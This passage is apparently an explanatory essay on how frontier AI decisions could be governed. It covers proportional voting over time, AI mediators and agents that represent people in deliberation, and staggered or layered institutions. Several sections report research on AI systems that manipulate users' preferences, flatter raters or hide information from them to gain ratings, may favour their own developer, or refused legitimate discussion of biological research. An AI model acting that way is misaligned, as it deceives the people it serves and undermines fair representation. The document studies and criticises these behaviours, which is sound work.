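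Simpler rules are easier to explain but have worse faults. Perpetual Reset, also from Lackner's paper, adds 1 to a loser's weight and returns a winner's weight to 1. The two sides would take turns winning, so the 40 would win half the decisions. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes another of Lackner's rules, which gives each person a weight of 1/(1 + s), where s is their number of wins so far. It is proportional when preferences stay the same, but unanimous decisions distort it. If the series began with ten unanimous decisions, everyone's weight would be 1/11, and the 60 would win the next six contested decisions in a row. A developer in a hurry could exploit this by filling the agenda with safety measures that nobody opposes. Under Perpetual Consensus, a unanimous decision changes nothing as long as everyone's weight is above zero, because each person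 gains 1 and loses 1.

Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, prove that if a person's weight depends only on how often they have won, or only on how often they have lost, they can lose any number of decisions in a row after a long winning run. Perpetual Consensus limits losing runs, but for 100 voters Lackner's proof rules out only runs of 2,575 decisions or more. This is a worst-case bound, but it would not assure someone who cares about the next ten releases of winning any of them.

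### What proportionality over time requires

Real groups agree on some questions and split on others. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) explains a definition of a group's entitlement that allows for this. If s of n people agree on an option in each of k decisions, they are entitled to k × s/n wins, rounded down. The 40 cautious people are entitled to four wins if they agree on all ten decisions, and to two if they agree on only five.

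A win is an outcome that at least one member of the group approves, so four outcomes would satisfy the 40's claim even if each pleased a different member. A stricter version requires at least one member to approve as many outcomes as the group is entitled to win, and a weaker one requires only one win for any group entitled to at least one. No version guarantees every member a proportional share because, as *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* explains, no method can always deliver that.

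When people mark the options they approve of, a known rule guarantees the standard version of proportionality without knowing future decisions. This is harder with rankings, because if someone ranks full release first, restricted release second and delay third, it is unclear whether restricted release counts as a win for them. Hazon and colleagues ask whether a series of decisions can be proportional wherever the line is drawn between acceptable and unacceptable options. If the line falls at the same rank for everyone every time, this is always possible, but only for a planner who knows all the preferences in advance. If the line can differ from person to person, even that planner will sometimes fail. A regulator that wants to share out wins over time should therefore ask people which options they could accept, as well as which they like best.

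### The cost in total welfare

In the release example, proportionality reduces the total number of individual wins from 600 to 520, or by about 13 per cent. Guaranteeing the 40 a single win would reduce the total by only 20, even if there were 100 decisions and 6,000 possible wins.

Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, proves a similar result in general. The weaker guarantee reduces the best achievable total by a negligible fraction once decisions greatly outnumber voters. The reduction under the standard guarantee can stay large. In the worst cases, the best total without it exceeds the best total with it by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of voters, even when there are several times as many decisions as voters. In one case with a large reduction, a modest block of people wants the same option, while nearly all the others each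 want an option that nobody else wants.

Disagreements about frontier AI probably involve a few broad camps, which would keep the loss in total satisfaction from proportional rules closer to 13 per cent. The Moral Machine data also suggest a small loss. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, the single combined model behaved much like majority rule but gave only slightly higher average satisfaction than the proportional rules. However, these totals count every win equally, so they don't reflect how much each decision matters to the people who lose it.

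### Strategic voting when the agenda is unknown

*Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) shows that under a large family of weighted rules, nobody can get a better result in the current decision by lying about what they approve. But lying may get them a better result in a later decision. Suppose everyone wants a company to publish its safety tests, and all weights are 1. The 40 could pretend to prefer something else, which researchers call free-riding. Publication would still win with the support of the 60, and Perpetual Consensus would deduct weight only from them. The 40 would then win the next contested decision by 80 to 20 instead of losing it by 60 to 40.

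Free-riding is less tempting when nobody knows which decisions are coming, because people may build up weight and then find no decision worth using it on. Borodin and Lueger argue that protection within the current decision may be enough if the future is very uncertain or if voters care mainly about the present. This argument applies better to the general public than to developers, who schedule their own releases and so have a good idea of which decisions are coming.

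Letting each person decide in turn removes the incentive to lie about preferences. Borodin and Lueger prove that this rule comes close to proportionality when there are many more decisions than voters. But with 100 people and ten decisions, 90 people would never get a turn. Borodin and Lueger know of no rule that always gives groups proportional shares and never rewards lying. According to Elkind and colleagues, majority rule never rewards lying, but any predictable method that maximises the wins of the worst-off person sometimes does. A regulator that expects organised lobbying might therefore reasonably accept a less proportional rule.

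### When to check whether the shares are fair

Giving a 60% majority six of ten decisions and a 40% minority the other four can still be unfair if the majority wins the first six. Early decisions may shape what the later ones are about, and people who discount the future at different rates will disagree about how much early wins are worth relative to late ones.

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, use the term "temporal pluralism" for an AI system that reflects different stakeholders' values at different times. To score such a system, they record how well each stakeholder has done so far, choose which dates count, and combine the records from those dates with a formula such as Nash welfare. A long-term test uses only the final record, a periodic test uses the records at regular intervals, and an anytime test uses the record after every decision.

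Six wins for speed followed by four for caution would pass a long-term test but fail a periodic test held after every fifth decision, because speed would lead 5 to 0 at the first check. The order that Perpetual Consensus produces would do well on both tests, with a score of 3 to 2 at the first check and 6 to 4 at the end. No order could pass an anytime test based on Nash welfare, because one side has no wins after the first decision, which makes the product of the two sides' wins zero.

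A periodic test is probably the most useful of these for frontier AI, because a group can lose a few times in a row but does not have to wait years for its share. Somebody still has to choose the interval, and Klassen and colleagues note that some periods may matter more than others. For example, winning four decisions in a quiet year would hardly make up for losing every decision in the year when models became dangerous.

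### Where turn-taking fails

Turn-taking works when decisions are separate and about equally important. Suppose instead that the ten decisions are monthly votes on whether a company may publish the weights of one finished model. A vote against publishing holds only until the next month's vote. But if the 60 win the first vote, the company publishes, and the 40 cannot use a later turn to get the weights back.

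A side can also run out of influence before the decision it cares about most. At the fifth decision in the table, the votes of the 40 have no effect because their two earlier wins used up their influence. Those wins might have been short delays, while the fifth decision might be whether to publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The rule could also give the smaller side too much influence. At the second decision, the 40 can outvote the 60, even if the result would permanently destroy a valuable model.

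Taking account of stakes only partly solves this. Suppose nine decisions are worth 1 unit each to everyone and the tenth is worth 20. Maximising the product of everyone's benefits would give the large decision to the 60 and all nine small ones to the 40, since 20³ × 9² is 648,000 and the reverse gives 291,600. That might be fair if life went on as normal afterwards, but the small decisions couldn't compensate the 40 if the large one led to a catastrophe that killed everyone.

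Another approach, which Lackner calls storable votes, lets people express strong feelings by saving their votes for the decisions they care about most. But they have to guess how many votes to keep, and a group could use its last ones a month before an irreversible decision.

Lackner also warns that giving minorities a regular share of wins may not be justified in high-stakes political decisions, particularly where some people hold extremist opinions that harm society. For example, if 5 per cent of people wanted every model to give instructions for making weapons, they should not get their way one time in twenty.

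Turn-taking therefore works better for decisions that people can revisit, such as a chatbot's default behaviour or the length of a short pause. Irreversible decisions need their own rule, perhaps a higher threshold of support agreed beforehand. People would then dispute which decisions qualify, because cautious people would have a reason to call every release irreversible and developers would have a reason to say none are.

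### When AI changes what people want

Weighted voting works well when people change their minds, because they vote afresh each time, but it works badly if the system they are voting on has changed their minds for them. Suppose a chatbot persuades the 40 to agree with the 60. Every decision is then unanimous, everyone wins ten times out of ten, and Nash welfare is far higher than when the 60 won six times and the 40 won four. Klassen and colleagues point out that people who want similar things may be easier to please, so an AI system might gain by manipulating them into agreement.

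*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how a system can have an incentive to change people's preferences even if nobody intends it. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first one scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction over three or more steps will convert him, even though he would never have agreed to it beforehand.

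If the system instead served the preferences Bob had at the start, and he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would act to keep him one even if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts when a person's preferences change, and find a defect in each.

| Preferences the system serves | Reason for choosing them | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Those people have at each moment | They are the ones living through it | The system may gain by changing what they want |
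| Those they have at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Only the last verdict counts, so the system may do anything to win it |
| Those they had at the start | The system cannot raise its score by changing the standard | It may stop people from changing their minds, or make their later selves miserable |
| Those they would have had without the system | People can still develop naturally | The system cannot help them develop better preferences |
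| Those of the moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | This rules out manipulation | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those of the moment, with no planning ahead | Long schemes become impossible | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the system is less capable |
| A set that someone has judged correct | Good preferences would give good results | Someone has to decide which preferences are correct |
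| All the preferences they could come to have, so that none judges the result worse than inaction | No version of the person loses out | Inaction may be the only option left |

Some of these choices are already in use. Carroll and colleagues compare video recommenders to the first row, because these systems learn from clicks at each moment. Ordinary training on human feedback is closer to the second row, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot trained this way can get high ratings by flattering its raters or hiding information from them.

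These small, invented examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often real systems change people's preferences in this way. There is some evidence that widely used technology can shift opinion. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment before the 2018 American elections in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised, and research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less varied. Neither result shows that chatbots have changed what people think about releasing chatbots, but chatbots have more than a billion users, so even a small effect could decide a close vote.

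### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so they propose governing that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. A system could try to satisfy people only within five limits:

- It does not set people's short-term wants against their longer-term goals and values.
- People still approve of what happened when they look back at the end.
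- The change it causes in their preferences stays below a fixed limit at each step and in total.
- It does not make their factual mistakes worse.
- The less certain it is about what they want, the more it keeps their options open.

The third limit compares people's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as life without the system. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would favour faster release in each of three months without chatbots, but 61, 62 and 63 per cent favour it with them. The gaps of 1, 2 and 3 points add up to 6, which exceeds a total limit of 5, and the third month's gap also exceeds a monthly limit of 2. Kanwal and Tran intend the monthly limit to slow change down, but their formula restricts the size of the gap, not how suddenly it opens.

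The limits work better together. Approval in hindsight is weak protection by itself, because a system could change people's preferences until they approve, but that would be harder if it could change those preferences only slightly. Kanwal and Tran only sketch the proposal, leaving open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They accept that life without the system is a poor baseline where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They also leave most of the work on large groups, whose members influence one another, to later research.

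### Comparing the remedies

Repeated consultation works well when people honestly change their minds, as Amodei did between 2023 and 2026, but less well when they have been manipulated. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining a system on fresh preferences may not undo its influence on people whose views it has already locked in, since they may ask for more of the same. Likewise, the people running a new survey could mistake a chatbot's influence for what the public wants.

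Expiry dates on rules stop the preferences of 2026 from binding people in 2036 just because nobody changed the rules. But the system will have influenced the people who vote on renewal. It can also be dangerous for a safety rule to lapse while people argue about its replacement, so the old rule should probably stay in force for a fixed period while they decide.

Limits on influence deal with the cause, but they are the hardest of the three to enforce. A limit on how much views may change would also restrict learning as well as manipulation. Members of citizens' assemblies sometimes change their views after hearing evidence, and a chatbot that explained the same evidence well might break the limit. The rule against worsening factual mistakes would help separate the two, but many disputes about AI are over forecasts that nobody can yet check.

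A regulator could combine the three remedies. It could put the same questions to a panel every year and pay some members, chosen at random, to give up chatbots for a few months beforehand, much as in the Facebook experiment. If their answers came to differ from the other members' answers, the regulator would have a rough estimate of the chatbots' influence, though probably an underestimate, because those who gave up chatbots would still live among people who used them.

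If the panel's earlier and later preferences supported the same option, the regulator could act on them with some confidence. If they conflicted, it could choose the option that was easiest to reverse. For a finished model, that would usually mean waiting. Waiting also has drawbacks, so it should have an expiry date too.

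## Whether AI agents can represent people in deliberation

Even a regulator that surveyed a panel every year would have to make most frontier AI decisions between surveys. There are many such decisions, and some have to be made within a few hours or depend on evidence that has to stay secret. Snohomish's members spent 40 hours on one decision. At that rate, ten decisions a year would take a person ten working weeks. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether AI can do some of this work for people.

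In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty as a trilemma, an idea they take from James Fishkin. A good process would include everybody, count them equally and let them think the matter through, but existing methods fall short on at least one of these. Elections don't require discussion, deliberative polls provide plenty of it but only for a few hundred people, and organised groups may dominate online forums, which anyone can join.

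AI could act as a mediator, drafting text for participants, who can reject a bad draft. It could also represent people who are absent, but then its mistakes may go unnoticed.

### How AI mediators draft group statements

The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who wrote about reaching agreement through communication. It works like this:

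1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements, for example 32, that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group's members rank the best few drafts themselves.
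5. Members criticise the winning draft, the system revises it in the same way, and they vote again.
6. Members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The voting rule is the Schulze method, which can still pick a winner when majorities form a cycle. With three options in such a cycle, it in effect ignores the narrowest majority. In the earlier example, that is the 60 people who preferred delay to full release, so full release would win. Using an AI mediator therefore still requires choosing a voting rule.

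*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. The margin was fairly small, but the AI produced its statements in seconds, while human mediators took minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. A small, dated model trained on participants' rankings predicted their preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model.

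Minority opinions influenced the first statement roughly in proportion to their numbers, and more than proportionally after the criticisms. But *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that these results are only averages. A 40 per cent minority could have twice its share of influence in one discussion and none in the next, and the average would still look fair. A voting rule with a proven guarantee would protect minorities better.

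Critics also question whether deliberation should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce it. Aiming for consensus is risky in frontier AI decisions because people who disagree about a release may all endorse a sentence such as "release the model responsibly", which the developer could then present as consent.

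Vague statements could become more common as groups grow. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding a statement for each group, and then combining the statements ten at a time. People could inspect the text at every stage. However, if 100 of the 1,000 shared an unusual opinion and there was one of them in each group, their view might disappear in the first round. Nobody has yet shown that the method works at this scale.

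Sara Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, which keeps disagreements visible by producing several statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the aim as a set of *k* statements that together represent a group's different perspectives. A language model writes a statement for people with similar opinions, sets aside the people that statement satisfies, and then writes another for the rest.

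Suppose five statements are to represent the views of 100 people, so that any 20 who agree deserve one. If 40 favour full release, 35 delay and 25 restricted release, the supporters of full release get two statements and the other groups get one each. The last statement has to suit the remaining 15 supporters of delay and 5 supporters of restricted release. The five statements represent the disagreement fairly, provided the model correctly predicts what each person would support. A regulator would still have to decide whether to allow the release.

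### Agents that speak for absent people

Both methods need people to write down their opinions each time. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that could take part on people's behalf. Each agent first interviews the person it will represent. Five agents then discuss the policy in writing, each sending one message per round, and another AI system, the Policy Writer, redrafts the policy after every round. The agents use aliases, which hide the social status of the people they represent. This addresses part of Lynn Sanders's complaint about deliberation.

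The first experiment used invented characters instead of real people. In 1,000 discussions, their agents wrote rules for groups of AI agents working together. Some of the ideas were interesting, such as protecting an agent that reports another's misconduct, but the characters were too easy to please. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Characters found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 per cent of the time, but they also found it in the policy of a group they had not joined 69 per cent of the time.

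The researchers therefore gave the agents a budget to divide among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. For AI in biological research, the priorities were developers' accountability for bioweapons, scientific freedom, medical innovation and tight restrictions. To measure influence, they compared the group's budget with the one each character wanted. For example, if a character wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 but the group gave each priority 25, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15. Subtracting half their total, 20, from 100 gives a similarity score of 80.

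The researchers started 6,000 discussions and kept 5,947, because models refused to discuss biological research in the other 53. Refusals like these would be a serious fault in a representative, since many frontier AI decisions are about dangerous capabilities.

Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences as numbers or spoke later in the round. An instruction to be more analytical made no significant difference. Agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large had the least, with GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in between. A second set of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, gave these estimates:

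| Change to one agent | Gain in similarity to its character's budget |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 points |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-point scale | 0.34 points |
| Stating preferred percentages | 2.45 points |
| Stating exaggerated percentages | 2.12 points |
| Speaking one place later in the round | 0.44 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.28 points |

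The effect of having an agent at all also looks small. The final budgets scored 75.0 points for similarity to what a character wanted if it had an agent in the discussion and 68.8 if it did not, a difference of 6.2. Lengthening messages from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4 points, and going from the most to the least cooperative setting about 3.1. If these effects add up, the two settings together matter about as much as having an agent.

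Organisers could set a word limit and rotate the speaking order. They could also give everyone the same model, but then one company would supply every representative.

### How people judged their agents

In a preregistered study, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting a budget. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy without any discussion.

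Anthis and colleagues report that the agents recovered 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The gap is the difference between people's ratings of the single AI system and of taking part themselves. The study measured satisfaction in three ways, and the share recovered varied a good deal:

| Measure | Agents' lead over the single system | Lead of taking part over the single system | Share of gap recovered |
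|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | About 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | About 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The leads are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. The percentages depend on the baseline as well as on the agents. If people had disliked the single system enough to widen the questionnaire gap from 0.38 to 0.76, the same agents would have recovered 84 per cent of it. The figures also don't measure how accurately the agents represented people or whether they wrote good policies, although participants generally thought their agents were accurate.

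Nobody in the study talked to another participant. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans. One person found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in the direct discussion, and another felt that their own agent had been "steamrolled". People whose agents were less cooperative were more enthusiastic about being represented. But if everyone chose such an agent, nobody would gain an advantage and agreement might be harder to reach. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate the system.

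The study also left out the technical and confidential subjects for which agents might be most useful. An agent could read secret test results that its owner isn't allowed to see. But the owner then couldn't read everything the agent said about them, and would need an independent inspector to check the agent's statements.

### Agents that act from memory

On Habermolt, a public website, agents can join discussions without their users knowing. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how each agent interviews its user and keeps written notes. At regular intervals, the agent looks for discussions that its notes seem to cover, writes an opinion for the user and ranks the proposed group statements. It can also propose a statement. The site picks the winning statement by the Schulze method and recalculates the result after every change. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which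 had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after an interview on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 after an interview, where 1 is the maximum. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that agents default to the model's usual answers when they lack specific instructions.

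That is a problem for decisions with a 90-minute deadline, because an agent would have to work from memory. It would be safer to interview people in advance about particular emergencies, such as an order to withdraw a model.

Users can correct what their agents write, which future generations could never do with an AI system that spoke for them. But only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion, even though the site emails them each week about the agent's action most likely to misrepresent them. Some of the others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, but many probably never read them. Correcting an agent's notes also doesn't change its earlier opinions in other discussions.

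Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of writing the group's statement and concluded that statements which represent everyone tend to be hard to act on. Two AI judges gave statements from the site's own method 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practicality, and gave those from a single model told to be specific 3.9 and 2.9. But the judges disagreed about how well the specific statements represented people. One preferred them to an ordinary summary in 26 per cent of comparisons and the other in 87 per cent, so the trade-off between representing everyone and being practical may be weaker than it seems.

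### When agents know little about the people they represent

Agents are least reliable when they have only a person's demographic details. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. They gave each of 498 agents the age, sex, province, occupation and party of one participant. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0 per cent at first, 59.3 per cent after they had studied the subject and 59.2 per cent after the discussions. The agents' initial support ranged from 29 to 89 per cent across six models, and with every model a majority ended up opposed.

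The agents' discussions looked convincing but had little effect on the results. Hiding agents' messages from one another changed their final support by at most 9 percentage points. Agents were also less likely to change sides if an argument came from another participant than if it had no named source. When the same argument was presented as an agent's own earlier statement, the agent changed sides at least 81 per cent of the time.

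Jang and colleagues think such simulations may be more useful for finding arguments than for predicting opinion. An assembly could use them to look for objections its briefing missed. Agents that have interviewed real people should do better because they have more than five facts to work with, but the same test would show whether they respond to what other agents say.

Models' default opinions do not match those of the world's population. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) describes *The Economist*'s comparison of 25 models with the World Values Survey, which asks, for example, whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The comparison plots countries and models on two scales, one from economic and physical security to tolerance and self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values.

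Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 Flash went further towards self-expression than Sweden, the most extreme country. Every model was in the more tolerant half except Talkie, whose training data contains only text published before 1931. Even Talkie was less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa, and no model reflected their values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) similarly found that American values persist in Chinese models. Using models from several countries may therefore add less variety than expected.

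A model may accurately represent someone who has told it what they think, even if its own answers differ from theirs. Its own answers matter more when it has to guess the person's views, as Habermolt's agents did. Misrepresentation may be especially likely in decisions about AI. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-4 were much more optimistic than people about human-level AI. GPT-4 is an old model, so researchers should repeat the test on the models that would represent people now.

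### A developer's model in decisions about the developer

Most of the researchers who tested pluralistic agents work at Google DeepMind, and in the human study Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash both represented people and wrote the policies. Some of the budget priorities, such as higher taxes on AI companies and liability for cyberattacks carried out with their models, affected Google's interests. This doesn't show that Gemini favoured Google, but a company that used the same arrangement to decide whether to delay its own model would control the interviews, the arguments and the final text.

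Landemore proposes using AI models to run a fast global consultation as the first of three tiers, but warns that a single model's draft would be traceable to a company with a stake in the outcome. Using several models could leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control them, and those companies might all prefer light regulation. An agent that worked only for the person it represents, as a lawyer does, would have a clearer duty, but someone would still have to check that the agent fulfilled it.

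An independent auditor could run several tests before anyone relied on such agents:

| Question | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Does an agent report its person's views accurately? | Ask both the same new questions separately | More mistakes for some groups, such as people who write non-standard English |
| Does it favour its developer? | Swap the developer's name for a rival's and repeat the discussion | The decision changes |
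| Do agents respond to one another? | Repeat the discussion with their messages hidden | The decision stays the same every time |
| Do they have equal influence? | Change the length, tone and order of messages without changing the views | Some people's preferences count for more |

The auditor could also use existing methods. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* makes models choose between pairs of companies, people and countries thousands of times and ranks the results, which could show whether a model prefers its own developer. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes that regulators continually compare models' answers with World Values Survey samples. Neither method shows how a model behaves when it speaks for someone else, so the name-swapping test would be more direct. The auditor should test the exact version and instructions that the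 agents will use, and should not depend on the developer for its fee.

Someone has to decide what an agent should do for people before testing how accurately it does it. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes agents that follow people's stated preferences from agents that act in people's best interests, even against those preferences. An agent that acts in people's best interests might help someone who had misunderstood a technical risk. It would be a poor choice for decisions about its own developer, because the company could defend any bias as better judgement. In those decisions, an agent should follow the instructions of the person it represents, and abstain when it has none.

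## How staggered terms and layered bodies would work

When an AI agent abstains because its owner has left no instructions, other people have to decide. They need to follow changes in public opinion without reversing policy every few months. One way is to give a body staggered terms, so that only some members leave at each renewal and the majority changes gradually. Another is to use layered institutions, in which several bodies decide different parts of one question at different speeds or levels of generality. A slow body can then set limits for a fast one.

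### The arithmetic of staggered terms

Suppose a body has k equal parts and replaces one of them at each renewal. If each new part matches public opinion on the day it takes office, and its members keep their views, the body's support for a policy is the average of public support at the last k renewals.

A staggered body might replace one third of its members at each renewal, with each new group matching public opinion at the time. If public support for slowing AI has been 40 per cent for years, then rises to 60 per cent just before renewal 1 and stays there, the body's support after that renewal is (60 + 40 + 40)/3, or about 47 per cent. The table compares this body with two whose members all leave together.

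| | Public support | Three-part body | Body replaced whole at renewal 1 | Body replaced whole at renewal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| After renewal 1 | 60% | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| After renewal 2 | 60% | 53% | 60% | 40% |
| After renewal 3 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The staggered body has a majority for a slowdown after renewal 2. When a body's members all change at once, the delay depends on luck. One such body in the table follows the public immediately, while the other does not do so until renewal 3.

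Staggering protects mainly against brief swings in opinion. Suppose an accident raises support for a slowdown to 65 per cent just before one renewal, and support then falls back to 40. A body replaced whole at that renewal would keep its 65 per cent majority for a full term, while support in the three-part body would peak at about 48 per cent. If support stayed at 40 per cent at the other renewals, it would have to exceed 70 per cent at a single renewal to win a majority in a three-part body, and 80 per cent in a four-part one. In a six-part body, even unanimous public support at one renewal would produce only a tie.

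A company or party that controlled every appointment at one renewal would get a third of the seats in a body renewed in thirds, and would need to control two renewals in a row for a majority. But under the 80 per cent rule that the Snohomish assembly used, a third of the seats would be enough to block every proposal.

Staggered terms delay the effect of a change in public opinion. If a third of the seats are renewed every two years, as in the US Senate, and support moves from 40 to 60 per cent just after a renewal, the new majority waits almost four years for a majority of the seats. With renewals every six months it waits almost a year, which is still a long time in a field where companies postpone training runs by weeks. The delay is longest when the public is closely divided. If support jumped to 80 per cent, a single renewal would be enough.

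The length of the terms causes more of this delay than staggering does. If a council replaces all its members every 18 months, their time in office ranges from 0 to 18 months and averages 9 over the cycle. If it replaces a third of them every six months, the members' average time in office ranges only from 6 to 12 months, and still averages 9 over the cycle. A country that wants fresher opinions should therefore shorten the terms rather than give up staggering.

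These figures assume a lottery or a proportional election. If a simple majority wins every seat up for renewal, the share in the first example rises from 0 to 33, 67 and then 100 per cent, so the majority changes at the same renewal but the body's make-up shifts much further. Members may also change their minds while in office, which would shorten the delay.

### Ostbelgien's Citizens' Council

In February 2019 the parliament of Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium with nearly 80,000 people, voted to create a permanent Citizens' Council. *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz, 2019) describes it as the first of its kind with a basis in law. The council has 24 members who serve for 18 months, and a lottery replaces eight of them every six months. It therefore has three staggered groups, like the body in the table.

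The council chooses subjects and hands each one to a temporary citizens' assembly, which makes the policy recommendations. Any resident can suggest a subject. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) explains that the lottery for council seats is open only to people who have already served in an assembly, so members know what they are asking others to do. The council also decides how large each assembly will be and when it must report, and it checks afterwards what the government has done.

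Parliament can reject the recommendations, but it has to debate them twice within a year. The first assembly, on health care, took six months in 2020, partly because of the pandemic, and made 14 recommendations, according to the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. Seven of these had some effect, including a scholarship for nursing students. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, some in modified form. In 2022, an assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools. A later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025.

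This is a substantial record for an advisory body, though parliament might have made some of the changes anyway. OIDP, an international network for participatory democracy, says only about 10 per cent of the people invited agree to take part. The short terms are meant, it says, to avoid parliament-like careers and give every resident an opportunity to serve, but there are only 16 new seats a year, so few residents ever will.

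A country could easily give a council on frontier AI the same power to set the agenda that Ostbelgien's council has. Participants in Meta's forums had no way to ask whether the company should build a stronger model, but a council like Ostbelgien's could put that question to an assembly even if a developer objected. The process would be too slow to rule on a release, because a single assembly can take six months.

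### The Federal Reserve Board

The US Federal Reserve Board supervises banks and helps set interest rates. Its seven governors have 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. The president nominates governors and the Senate confirms them. On that schedule, a president would fill two seats in four years and would need a second term to choose a majority.

In practice, Federal Reserve governors often leave early. Donald Trump in his first term and Joe Biden each appointed four new governors, a majority of the board. Long terms therefore protect a body less than they appear to, unless members have good reasons to stay. Members also need to be hard to dismiss. A president may remove a governor only "for cause", and in August 2025 Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook on that ground. She went to court to keep her seat.

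The board's history also suggests that a body can change its members slowly and still act quickly. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the committee on which the governors sit cut interest rates twice within two weeks, both times outside its regular schedule. A frontier AI regulator could likewise have terms of several years and the power to act within hours. But 14-year terms would be far too long. If every governor served a full term, the average governor would have been appointed about seven years ago, before anyone had used ChatGPT.

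### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike the other two bodies, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over a frontier developer. It has five seats for people with no financial stake in Anthropic. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic later said that trustees elect their successors in consultation with the company.

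The public has no part in choosing trustees, so the averaging formula does not apply. If trustees always chose people who agreed with them, a Trust in which 40 per cent favoured a slowdown would stay at 40 per cent whatever happened to public opinion. But its membership does change, and only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains from the original five. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the others in October 2026 as Stubbs, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the head of a security think tank. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when a former judge left the Trust to become an Anthropic executive. A waiting period before trustees could join the company would better protect their independence.

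The Trust's main power is over the board of directors. The Trust holds a special class of stock with the right to elect and remove a majority of directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company's share offering in November. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) puts that majority at four of seven. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Trustees who thought a release was reckless would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

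They would at least hear about some decisions beforehand. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

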